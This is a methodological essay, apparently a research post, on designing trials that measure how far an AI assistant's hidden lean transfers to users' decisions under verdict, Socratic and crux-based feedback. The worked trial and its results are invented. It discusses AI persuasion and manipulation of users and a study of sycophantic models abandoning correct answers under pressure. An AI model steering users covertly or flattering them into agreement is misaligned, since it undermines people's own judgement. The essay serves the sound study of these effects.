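Giving people a fact sheet may not equalise what they take in, though. Costello, Rabb and colleagues studied people with conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Some talked to a model that tried to reduce those beliefs, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to the model about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points in each experiment, but the list lowered it by only about 1.

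The list differed from the conversation in several ways at once, because nobody had tailored it to the reader or written it to persuade. Something besides facts may also have reduced belief. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, and the model used less evidence and more reflective questions than it does with older conspiracy theories. Belief still fell by about as much as in the Kirk experiment. The researchers did not vary the questions at random, so their effect is unknown.

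### Should good reasons count against an assistant?

One view is that an assistant that changes people's minds only by giving them good reasons is doing what advice should do. Anthropic describes disempowering interactions as ones that reduce people's ability to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgments and act on their own values. Learning that a deadline is unrealistic reduces none of these abilities. A score that penalised such learning would also reward unhelpful assistants, since one that answered every plan with "Interesting, tell me more" would have a lean gap of about zero.

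The opposing view is that good reasons for one side are only half of the reasons. On a balanced question, the coin flip gives some leaders sound arguments for testing behaviour and others sound arguments for studying internals, and each group may conclude that the arguments favour its project. In everyday use there is no coin flip, so a model with a consistent stance could give everyone arguments for the same side. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) avoids judging the means of influence in its main measure, which it calls "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because a changed belief may reflect both kinds of influence.

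The two sides disagree less if users would keep their new positions after hearing what the assistant left out. Experimenters can test this by showing users the omitted considerations after they give their final position, then asking them to answer again. If the gap closes, users were following the reasons they had, and the assistant's selection of considerations caused the gap. If the gap remains, it has another cause, such as deference to the assistant or reluctance to change their answer twice.

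The lean gap should include movement caused by good reasons, because it measures how much the assistant's side determined the outcome. Whether that influence was objectionable is a separate judgment, and the second answer provides evidence about this that the gap alone can't.

### Unequal amounts of feedback

Some formats take longer than others. After adjusting for task order, Sharmin and colleagues estimated that students spent 2.03 times as long revising a mathematical problem after Socratic feedback as after direct feedback (95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.26). In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), people spent an average of 393 seconds with a chatbot, 180 seconds more than with a single AI-written message.

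Feedback with and without a verdict can also differ in the number of turns, words and considerations, and not always in the same direction. Feedback with a verdict can cover more considerations per minute, which should enlarge its gap. Questions keep users thinking for longer, which might increase the assistant's influence or give users time to find objections.

The amount of text the AI writes may matter less than one would expect. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a full dialogue, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. In the first experiment, halving the AI's output made no detectable difference. But that comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so it could have missed a moderate effect of length.

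Experimenters should fix the number of turns and considerations in advance and set a minimum time. If a format inherently needs more time, they can create a short version of every format with two considerations and a long version with six, and assign the versions at random. They would then see how much the extra considerations add to the gap within each format.

Adjusting for time after the trial looks like an easier solution, but it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose half the users know the subject well and half are new to it, and both formats have the same influence:

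| Users | Lean gap in either format | Spend over five minutes with a verdict | Spend over five minutes with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the subject | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| New to the subject | 16 | No | Yes |

The overall gap is 10 points in both formats. If a researcher tries to make the comparison fair by including only people who spent more than five minutes, the gap is still 10 points for questions but falls to 4 for verdicts, because the only verdict users left are the knowledgeable ones, who are harder to move. Questions then look two and a half times as influential as verdicts. If knowledgeable users were easier to move, verdicts would look more influential instead.

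Adding time to the regression can cause the same kind of error. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains that adjusting for anything the treatment may have changed can bias a result in any direction and by any amount. It found the practice in 35 of 75 experimental articles that three leading political science journals published between 2012 and 2014. Researchers should also base any exclusion on something measured before the feedback began, and not drop users because they sent few messages, skimmed the reply or misidentified the format.

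### Leaving early and not asking

A tiring or irritating format loses more people before the final question. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1 percent of people in the full dialogue did not give a final rating, compared with 0.8 percent of those who read a single message. If stubborn users give up on Socratic questions, those who remain will be easier to influence and the Socratic gap will be too large. The gap will be too small if users with no firm opinion leave instead.

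Dropout can produce a lean gap without any influence. Suppose 100 users get each lean, half of them start at 30 and half at 70, and nobody changes their mind. One in five users whose assistant challenges their view drops out. Under the lean toward behaviour testing, the ten who leave all started at 30, so the remaining users average 52.2. Under the opposite lean, the ten who leave all started at 70, so the remaining users average 47.8, which makes the gap 4.4 points.

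Both groups lost ten people, so comparing dropout rates would not reveal the problem. Researchers need to check whether the starting positions of those who left differ between leans. In this example, adjusting for starting position would remove the false gap. It would not help if the people who left were more stubborn than others who started in the same place.

A common check is to assume that everyone who dropped out kept their starting position. In the example, this brings the gap back to zero. In *Just the Facts*, the effect of the dialogue was still 12.5 points under this assumption, so dropout could not explain the result. In the second experiment of Orchinik and Rand's study of warnings, dropout was 7.9 percent without a warning and 11.6 percent with the most specific one. They instead checked the pooled estimate without that warning, and it hardly changed.

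Another check, Lee bounds, gives a range for the effect. Researchers remove the highest scorers from the group that kept more people until both groups have kept the same share, then start again and remove the lowest scorers instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used this method because dropout differed between conditions in two of its four studies, and the AI's advantage stayed above zero at both ends of the range. The method assumes that a treatment that makes some people leave doesn't make others stay. That assumption fails when people on each side leave if the feedback leans against their view, as in the example.

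Optional advice causes a similar problem. Participants in the fact-checking study by Sabouri and colleagues asked for advice in 77 percent of trials, and the researchers fitted their models only to those trials. People who have found several of the AI's questions unhelpful may ask for advice only on the hardest claims, so the format of the advice can change which cases are compared.

The main analysis should include everyone who could have asked for feedback, whether or not they did. This measures the effect of offering a format, which combines how often people use it with how much it moves them. Experimenters can measure the effect of reading the feedback by showing everyone the first reply.

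### Pleasing someone and sticking to an answer

Users may report the position they think the researchers want, or the one the assistant seems to favor. This should enlarge the verdict-style gap most, because users can see the favored answer in a verdict but have to guess it from questions. Leakage checks show how easily they can guess it. Enlarging the verdict-style gap more would make the retained share too low, and questions would look safer than they are.

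In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not produce larger shifts. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for people who weren't told. This is some evidence against a strong wish to please among participants, though the announcement could have made some people more obliging and others more resistant.

Decisions about real money give a firmer test, because people would have to give up money to please someone. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT, with another person or with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice measurably changed how much they chose to give. With about 150 people in each condition, the experiment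 could have missed a modest effect.

A gap between opinions and actions doesn't prove that the opinions were insincere, since acting also takes effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found no reliable relation between how much each changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour (correlation 0.18). Instructions to use information changed attitudes most, but had no such advantage for behaviour. Eight strategies are too few to estimate a correlation well. Even so, a feedback format that shifts users' stated opinions less toward the model's view might not shift their decisions less.

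Besides real stakes, experimenters have two useful checks:

- They can disguise the follow-up some weeks later as an unrelated survey, so that there is nobody obvious to please.
- They can tell a random group which answer they expect. If a blatant hint moves people by 2 points, a wish to please is unlikely to explain a gap of 20.

Stating a position before the feedback can have the opposite effect, because people like to appear consistent. This shrinks the gap in every format. It may shrink the Socratic gap most if the questions make users defend their first answer in writing, which would again make the retained share too low.

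The effect may be small. *Just the Facts* normally had people set out their evidence for a belief before rating it. When they rated it first, their belief later fell by 10.3 points, close to the usual 10.9. But everyone gave a rating before the conversation, so the experiment could not show what happens when people don't commit to a view first.

Researchers can't solve this just by changing when they ask users about their starting positions. As a paper by Blackwell and colleagues describes, asking before a treatment can change how people respond to it, sometimes for weeks, while asking afterwards can pick up changes that the treatment caused. A good compromise is to ask a random half of users beforehand and compare their lean gap with everyone else's, which is possible because the gap requires only final positions.

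### Resisting an obvious push

Some users move less toward a view, or move away from it, when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. A verdict is the most obvious attempt to persuade, so this resistance should reduce the verdict-style gap most. If that gap falls from 20 points to 10 while the Socratic gap stays at 8, the retained share rises from 40 percent to 80 percent, even though the Socratic questions influence users no more than before.

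Experiments have found different levels of this resistance. Orchinik and Rand's warnings cut political persuasion by about half, and so did the fullest disclosure tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Dropout doesn't seem to explain the effect of that disclosure, since only 5 of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card quit while it was on screen. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, neither announcing the AI's aim nor presenting the exchange as a debate detectably weakened the effect. For each version, the researchers estimated a probability of at least 97 percent that it kept at least half the standard effect.

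The topic might explain the difference, because people may guard their political loyalties more closely than their beliefs about a particular event. The messages also differed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed that the chatbot had been ordered to hide its aim, which may have seemed more sinister than a plain announcement. Neither explanation makes clear how a research leader would react to a recommendation about a project.

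Whether resistance is a confound depends on the purpose of the trial. An organisation choosing a format for its staff should include resistance in the measured effect, because its staff will resist too. A researcher who wants to know how much of a view a question can convey should measure resistance separately, by telling a random half of users in every format that the assistant has been given a side. If this hardly changes the gap in the verdict-style format but reduces it in the Socratic format, the questions had influenced users partly because users did not suspect that the assistant had a side.

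### When the assistant gives way

An assistant can also stop expressing its lean. A sycophantic model that initially favours behaviour testing may switch to favouring internals once the leader defends the plan. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the assistants with an assigned stance had to maintain it only "if tenable". If a model stops expressing its lean more often in one format, that format will have a smaller gap because its treatment was weaker.

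*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) showed how much a model's firmness depends on its instructions. Naveed and Fain ran GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The baseline had no extra instructions. The "soft-sycophantic" version was told to be supportive but could raise concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

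All four versions did about equally well on a neutral test of general knowledge, with 53 to 54 percent of answers correct, but they differed in how readily they gave up their answers under pressure. On another test, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers, final accuracy was 81.9 percent for the objective version, 59.6 for the baseline, 44.7 for the soft-sycophantic version and 8.7 for the hard-sycophantic one.

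Two hundred people then used one of these versions to discuss three policy statements, on content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They changed their opinion ratings in 36 to 39 percent of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions, but the direction of change differed. Compared with the baseline, the objective version moved people 0.36 points toward disagreeing with the statements. People were also less confident after 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent for the baseline. They rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions, although it had been instructed to be respectful.

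No version was assigned a lean on the policies, so the study did not measure conclusion transfer. It covered three topics and one model, and its instructions changed agreement and warmth together, so people may have disliked the disagreement, the tone or both. The accuracy figures matter most for a comparison of formats. The instructions for a Socratic coach might tell a model to be supportive and follow the user's reasoning, which could make it lose its lean.

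Suppose either format produces a 20-point gap when the assistant expresses its lean and no gap when it doesn't. If the assistant expresses its lean in 90 percent of verdict-style conversations and 45 percent of Socratic ones, the average gaps will be 18 and 9 points. The retained share will be 50 percent because the lean appears half as often in the Socratic conversations, even though questions that express it are as influential as verdicts that do.

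It is hard to predict which format will make the model abandon its lean more often. A verdict gives users a claim to attack, and the model may retract it. Socratic feedback elicits the user's reasons at every turn, which gives the model more chances to follow them. Experimenters should therefore use the same instruction about holding the lean in every format and report the raters' checks on the lean separately for each format and starting position. The split by starting position matters because an assistant that keeps its lean only with users who already agree could move few people.

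Researchers should still keep every conversation in the analysis, but they can also divide each gap by the share of conversations in which the assistant kept its lean. In the example, 18 / 0.9 and 9 / 0.45 both give 20. This correction assumes that the lean had no influence in the other conversations. If it had some influence before the assistant gave way, the corrected figure will be too high, so researchers should report it alongside the original gap.

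### Shared conversations, topics and models

Even a trial that deals with all of these problems can produce a result that holds only for its own materials, partly because conversations may affect each other. Jones and colleagues kept all five of a student's conversations in the model's memory, and students in the first experiment learned after each one whether the final answer was right. By the last conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 95 percent of students, compared with 61 percent for one that had always been wrong. Liu and colleagues found that AI persuasion weakened over repeated questions, while human persuasion did not.

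Users who discuss several topics should start a fresh conversation for each one, with a new coin flip to set the model's lean. If one coin flip sets the lean for all of a user's topics, those conversations provide less evidence than the same number with different people. The usual correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where *m* is the number of conversations per user and *r* is the correlation between one user's answers. With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 conversations provide about as much evidence as 455 independent ones. Analysing each user's first topic separately would show whether earlier conversations had changed the later results.

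The number of topics similarly limits a trial's precision. Among treated participants in *Just the Facts*, the size of the belief change varied by conspiracy theory. Suppose the Socratic lean gap has a standard deviation of 6 points across topics. With four topics, the choice of topics alone gives the average gap a standard error of 6 / √4 = 3 points, however many people take part. With 36 topics, it falls to 1 point. Every topic should appear in every format and under both leans, unlike the claims in Sabouri and colleagues' fact-checking study.

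Models change faster than researchers can run trials on them. OpenAI has already withdrawn GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first experiment. In *Just the Facts*, the standard dialogue reduced belief by 10.9 points in the experiment with a GPT-4 model and by 14.6 points in the one with GPT-5.2. The participants and some procedures also differed, so the newer model may not be the cause of the larger reduction. Experimenters should randomly assign participants to at least two models and keep each model's version fixed throughout the trial. If they also publish the instructions and the pool of considerations, others can repeat the trial later with whatever model people are using.

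## A trial of the three formats, worked through

The trial described here is a proposal. Nobody has run it, and all its results are invented. Participants play a research leader who has to choose between two defensible projects, such as studying a model's internals and testing its behaviour. The researchers prepare 12 choices of this kind, so that the result doesn't hang on one topic, and give each participant one of them at random. Chance also decides which of nine groups the participant joins:

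| Condition | Assigned leans | Groups | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-style | Both | 2 | 576 |
| Socratic | Both | 2 | 576 |
| One-sided crux-based | Both | 2 | 576 |
| Balanced crux-based | Both | 2 | 576 |
| Reflection alone | None | 1 | 288 |

The balanced condition needs a coin flip too, because the lean gap compares opposite leans. The model that selects the considerations still receives a lean, but it must pair each consideration with one from the other side that earlier raters found about equally strong. Its lean can then affect little more than which pairs it picks. The people who reflect alone show where users end up after the same amount of time with only their own thoughts.

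### From recruitment to follow-up

The order of events is close to that of a protocol Google DeepMind (2026) published for measuring manipulation by AI. In that protocol, participants state an attitude, are randomly assigned to a condition with or without AI, state their attitude again, complete a behavioural task and a survey, and are then debriefed.

Before recruiting, the researchers register their analysis plan and the smallest lean gap they would care about. They then recruit 2,880 adults with some experience of planning projects, expecting a tenth to leave before the end. The consent form mentions that the assistant may have instructions participants can't see. Everyone reads a page about the choice and answers two comprehension questions. Conlon and Schwardmann used the same check, and their participants got both right on the first attempt 90.7 percent of the time.

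Participants next mark their initial position from 0 to 100, rate their confidence and write a few sentences about their reasons. The assistant sees the reasons, because it needs them to find cruxes, but it doesn't see the number. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot usually learned from the opening message which way a participant was leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the leaning than one that opposed it. Hiding the number only partly prevents this, because people's reasons tend to reveal their preference.

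The assistant's lean must not depend on anything the participant has said. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment with 240 people on investment decisions, met this requirement by fixing in advance which of six rankings its AI would advocate, regardless of the participant's first choice.

The conversation lasts at least six minutes. The assistant raises four considerations over two messages, and the participant replies to each message. Every assistant has the same instruction about holding its lean. People in the reflection group spend the six minutes writing about the choice.

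Everyone then marks a final position, picks a project, rates their confidence again and explains the decision in their own words. Next, they say which project they think the assistant favoured. This question comes after the others because asking it earlier could make participants look for a lean. Raters who don't know the results of the coin flips check the transcripts for format and leakage, and check whether the assistant kept its lean.

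On the same day, participants get a debriefing like the one outlined earlier and mark their position again. Four weeks later, the researchers ask them to mark it once more.

The follow-up comes after the debriefing, so it can't show how long the influence would have lasted without the debriefing. Suppose the verdict-style gap is 20 points after the conversation, 9 after the debriefing and 7 four weeks later. The gap might have shrunk to 7 by then anyway. The researchers would still learn that the debriefing only partly worked and that some influence remained four weeks later, which matters for protecting participants in later trials.

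To find out, they would have to postpone the debriefing until after the follow-up for a random half of participants. The delay is easier to defend with fictional projects than with real ones, but it leaves people misinformed for a month, and an ethics board could reasonably refuse. The follow-up can also ask participants to make a new choice without an assistant. If participants who had answered questions now thought of more considerations on both sides, they would have learned something about making decisions that doesn't depend on the original lean.

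### How many people it needs

The main comparison is between two lean gaps, for example the verdict-style gap and the Socratic one. The researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations:

n per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 4 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 784

- **0.2** is the difference they want to detect. If final positions have a standard deviation of 20 points, it equals 4 points, such as a gap of 20 against one of 16.
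- **1.96** comes from the 5 percent significance level. An estimate counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
- **0.84** comes from the 80 percent power, the chance of a significant result when the true difference is 0.2. The true difference has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off for 80 percent of estimates to clear it.
- **7.84** is the square of 2.8, the sum of those two numbers.
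- **4** is the number of group averages in the comparison, two leans under each of two formats. Each average adds its own chance error.

Detecting a single gap of 0.2 would take 392 people per group, or 784 in all, because it involves only two averages. Comparing two gaps takes 3,136, four times as many. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the general rule that, with balanced data, the estimate of an interaction (a difference between differences) has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people.

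Knowing where people started makes the trial much cheaper. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, show that adjusting for initial position multiplies the number needed by 1 − r², where *r* is the correlation between initial and final positions. If *r* is 0.8, initial positions account for 64 percent of the variation in final ones. The other 36 percent is the noise that remains:

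784 × (1 − 0.8²) = 784 × 0.36 ≈ 282

Rounding up to 288 people per group puts 24 from each group on each of the 12 topics. The nine groups then need 2,592 people who finish, so the researchers recruit 2,880 to allow for dropouts.

The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, and the reduction in sample size depends heavily on it. At 0.7, the trial would need 400 people per group, and at 0.5 it would need 588. Borm and colleagues took the 0.7 in their example from records of 365 arthritis patients, and a trial of feedback should likewise take its figure from a pilot with people. Feedback that changes many minds will lower the correlation. The formula also assumes that initial position predicts final position equally well in every group, which would be false if verdicts drew everyone toward the same point and questions left people's positions unchanged.

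The number of people needed also depends on whether the gap shrinks, vanishes or reverses, which is why *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types. If the verdict-style gap is 0.3 standard deviations, the trial needs 282 people per group when the Socratic gap is 0.1, about 125 when it is zero, and 71 when it is −0.1.

In the invented results used earlier to explain scoring, the gaps were 20 points for verdicts, 8 for questions and 6 for cruxes. About 31 people per group would be enough to tell verdicts from questions, but telling questions from cruxes would take about 1,130, so the proposed trial cannot reliably compare the two non-verdict formats. The trial has only one main comparison. Planning three and dividing the 5 percent error rate among them would require about 377 people per group.

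With 288 people per group, the trial would have a good chance of showing that a gap is negligible. Each lean gap has a standard error of about 1 point, so if Socratic feedback transferred nothing, the researchers would have about an 82 percent chance of ruling out a gap of 3 points or more in either direction.

### When the users are scarce experts

A laboratory that wants to know how its senior researchers respond may have only 60 of them, but it can get more data by asking each for several decisions. Herdagdelen and colleagues collected five decisions from each analyst, and Sabour and colleagues gave each participant three scenarios. Conlon and Schwardmann balanced their conditions within each person, so everyone had at least three tasks without a chat and three with each version of the assistant.

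Suppose each of the 60 experts makes six decisions, one for each combination of format and lean, giving 60 decisions per combination. Under the same assumptions as before, the laboratory could detect a difference of about 8.7 points between two gaps, compared with 4 points in the full trial. In the invented results, it could distinguish verdicts from questions but would be very unlikely to distinguish questions from cruxes. It would also have to omit the balanced condition and the reflection group, or ask for more decisions.

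The decisions should concern unrelated projects. In the Anthropic trial, four analytical choices fed into one recommendation, which made the task realistic but meant that an early choice could constrain a later one. Each project should also appear in every format across the group of experts.

Three formats can come in six orders, and using each order equally often puts every format first, second and third for the same number of experts. This stops fatigue from favouring one format, but one format can still affect how experts respond to the next. An expert who has just read two blunt recommendations may suspect a motive behind the questions that follow. One who has spent half an hour examining cruxes may keep examining them when the assistant gives a verdict, and so resist the verdict better.

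Leaving a week between formats might help. The researchers can also analyze only each expert's first format, but that leaves 20 decisions per combination, enough to detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

A safer design gives each expert one format for all six decisions and varies only the lean. Each combination still gets 60 decisions. But an easily persuaded expert now appears in one format instead of all three, so differences between experts no longer cancel out. If individual lean gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points across experts, the smallest detectable difference rises from 8.7 to 12.4 points. I would use this design where the researchers expect seeing one format to affect how experts respond to another, and rotate the formats where they expect experts to differ widely in how easily they change their minds.

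### Simulated users as a pilot

Before taking any expert's time, researchers can run the whole procedure with language models playing the participants. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated people, each with a biography written without knowledge of the study. Researchers read the simulated people's reasoning to see whether people from different backgrounds might interpret a question differently. In this trial, simulated leaders could reveal that the scale is confusing, that the Socratic assistant makes a recommendation when pressed, or that the assistant drops its lean after two objections.

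The pilot can't also give a reliable estimate of the lean gap, because a simulated trial could easily find a Socratic gap that no real group would show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews comparisons between simulated and real participants. In the largest, which covered 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

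One problem is that a simulated person's traits can change with the treatment. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. If the coach is technical, the model may start to play a serious athlete, and if the coach is general, someone less active. The two conditions then contain different people, which randomisation was meant to prevent. Lin and colleagues propose checking for this by asking about something the treatment can't change, such as the user's race. Here, the researchers could ask simulated leaders how many years they have worked in research. If the answers differed between leans, the gap would be untrustworthy.

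Simulated users may also disagree for different reasons than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies to ChatGPT with replies that models wrote at the same point in the conversation. Real users pushed back 20.5 percent of the time when the assistant challenged their position and 8.2 percent when it endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases.

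That simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed the user's position, the simulator objected 16 percent of the time if another model had judged the position correct and 58 percent of the time if that model had judged it incorrect, even though the position was supposedly the simulator's own. Two Claude simulators came closer to real users' sensitivity to disagreement, so the choice of simulator matters. A disputed choice between research projects has no correct answer, so it is hard to predict how a simulator that checks facts would respond to one.

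A pilot of this kind would also be a poor basis for choosing the sample size. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who read online comments on three topics. The models changed their positions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most of them chose the neutral answer too often. The models also could not generate realistic initial positions. Researchers who estimated the standard deviation from such data would probably set it too low and recruit too few people.

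Realistic answers from simulated participants would not show that the estimated treatment effects are accurate either. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating treatment effects were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that best matched individual answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

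An automated test can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but how well those arguments work depends on who reads them and what that person already thought. For this reason, Gausen calls randomised trials with people the gold standard in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute.

Simulated answers can still supplement human ones. Hullman and colleagues describe a statistical calibration that uses real participants' answers to estimate the simulation's errors and correct for them. This might reduce the number of experts a trial needs, though how much depends on how good the simulation is.

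### Reading five possible results

The table gives invented lean gaps in points, each with a standard error of about 1.

| Result | Verdict-style | Socratic | One-sided cruxes | Balanced cruxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in all formats | 20 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| A gap only under verdicts | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A gap for one-sided but not balanced cruxes | 20 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| No gap, but more similar users | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
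| A gap away from the assistant's view | 20 | −6 | −4 | 0 |

If every format shows a gap, withholding the verdict has weakened the assistant's influence without removing it. A designer should then treat questions and cruxes as directional advice, and should not tell users that the assistant is neutral. The 6-point gap for balanced cruxes means that raising equally many points of equal rated strength for each side did not remove the influence. The trial would not show whether the remaining gap came from the choice of pairs, the wording, or users who guessed the lean and deferred to it. It also would not show that the model's latent stance is strong enough to have the same effect when nobody assigns a lean.

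The best result for non-verdict feedback is a gap that appears only under verdicts, but this is also the easiest result to claim too soon. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that people very often infer that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. In the table, however, the 90 percent interval for the Socratic gap runs from about −1.6 to 1.6, inside a 3-point bound, so the claim holds. The designer could make either non-verdict format the default for disputed judgments. But users may have avoided the influence only because they received less information, and a six-minute conversation provides little evidence about an assistant that people consult every day.

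When one-sided cruxes produce a gap and balanced ones don't, the likely cause is the selection of considerations, and the obvious remedy is to balance them. That is harder outside the trial, where the researchers had a prepared pool of considerations and raters to judge the strength of each one. A deployed assistant would have to find the other side's best points itself, and its own stance could affect which ones it rates as best. The result also doesn't explain the 9-point Socratic gap, because the trial has no balanced Socratic condition. Adding one would take another 576 people.

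Suppose instead that no format shows a gap, but positions within each lean have a standard deviation of 16 points, compared with 20 in the reflection group. The trial could detect a fall to about 17. The missing verdict-style gap is suspicious, and the designer should first check whether the assistants kept their leans. If they all drifted back to the model's latent stance, users under both leans would have heard much the same view, and the trial would not have tested transfer.

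If raters confirm the leans, users may have converged because they learned the same facts. Conlon and Schwardmann also found convergence, and no evidence that extra thinking time, resistance or random noise explained it. The designer should compare the average for users who had an assistant with the average for the reflection group, who had none. If the averages were 58 and 50 on topics where the model's latent stance favours the upper end, that would hint at a shared pull that the lean gap can't detect, although better arguments on that side would produce the same difference.

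The Socratic gap of −6 in the last row means that people whose assistant leaned toward behaviour tests finished 6 points closer to studying internals than people whose assistant leaned the other way. Users were therefore not independent of the assistant's lean, and anyone who knew about the effect could exploit it by giving the assistant the opposite lean. The positive gap under verdicts makes a simple coding error unlikely. Users may have noticed the push and resisted it, or they may have built a stronger case for their plan while answering questions about its weak points. This evidence does not justify adopting the format. A further trial could test the two explanations with two of the variations suggested earlier, revealing the coin flip to some users and having some only read the questions.
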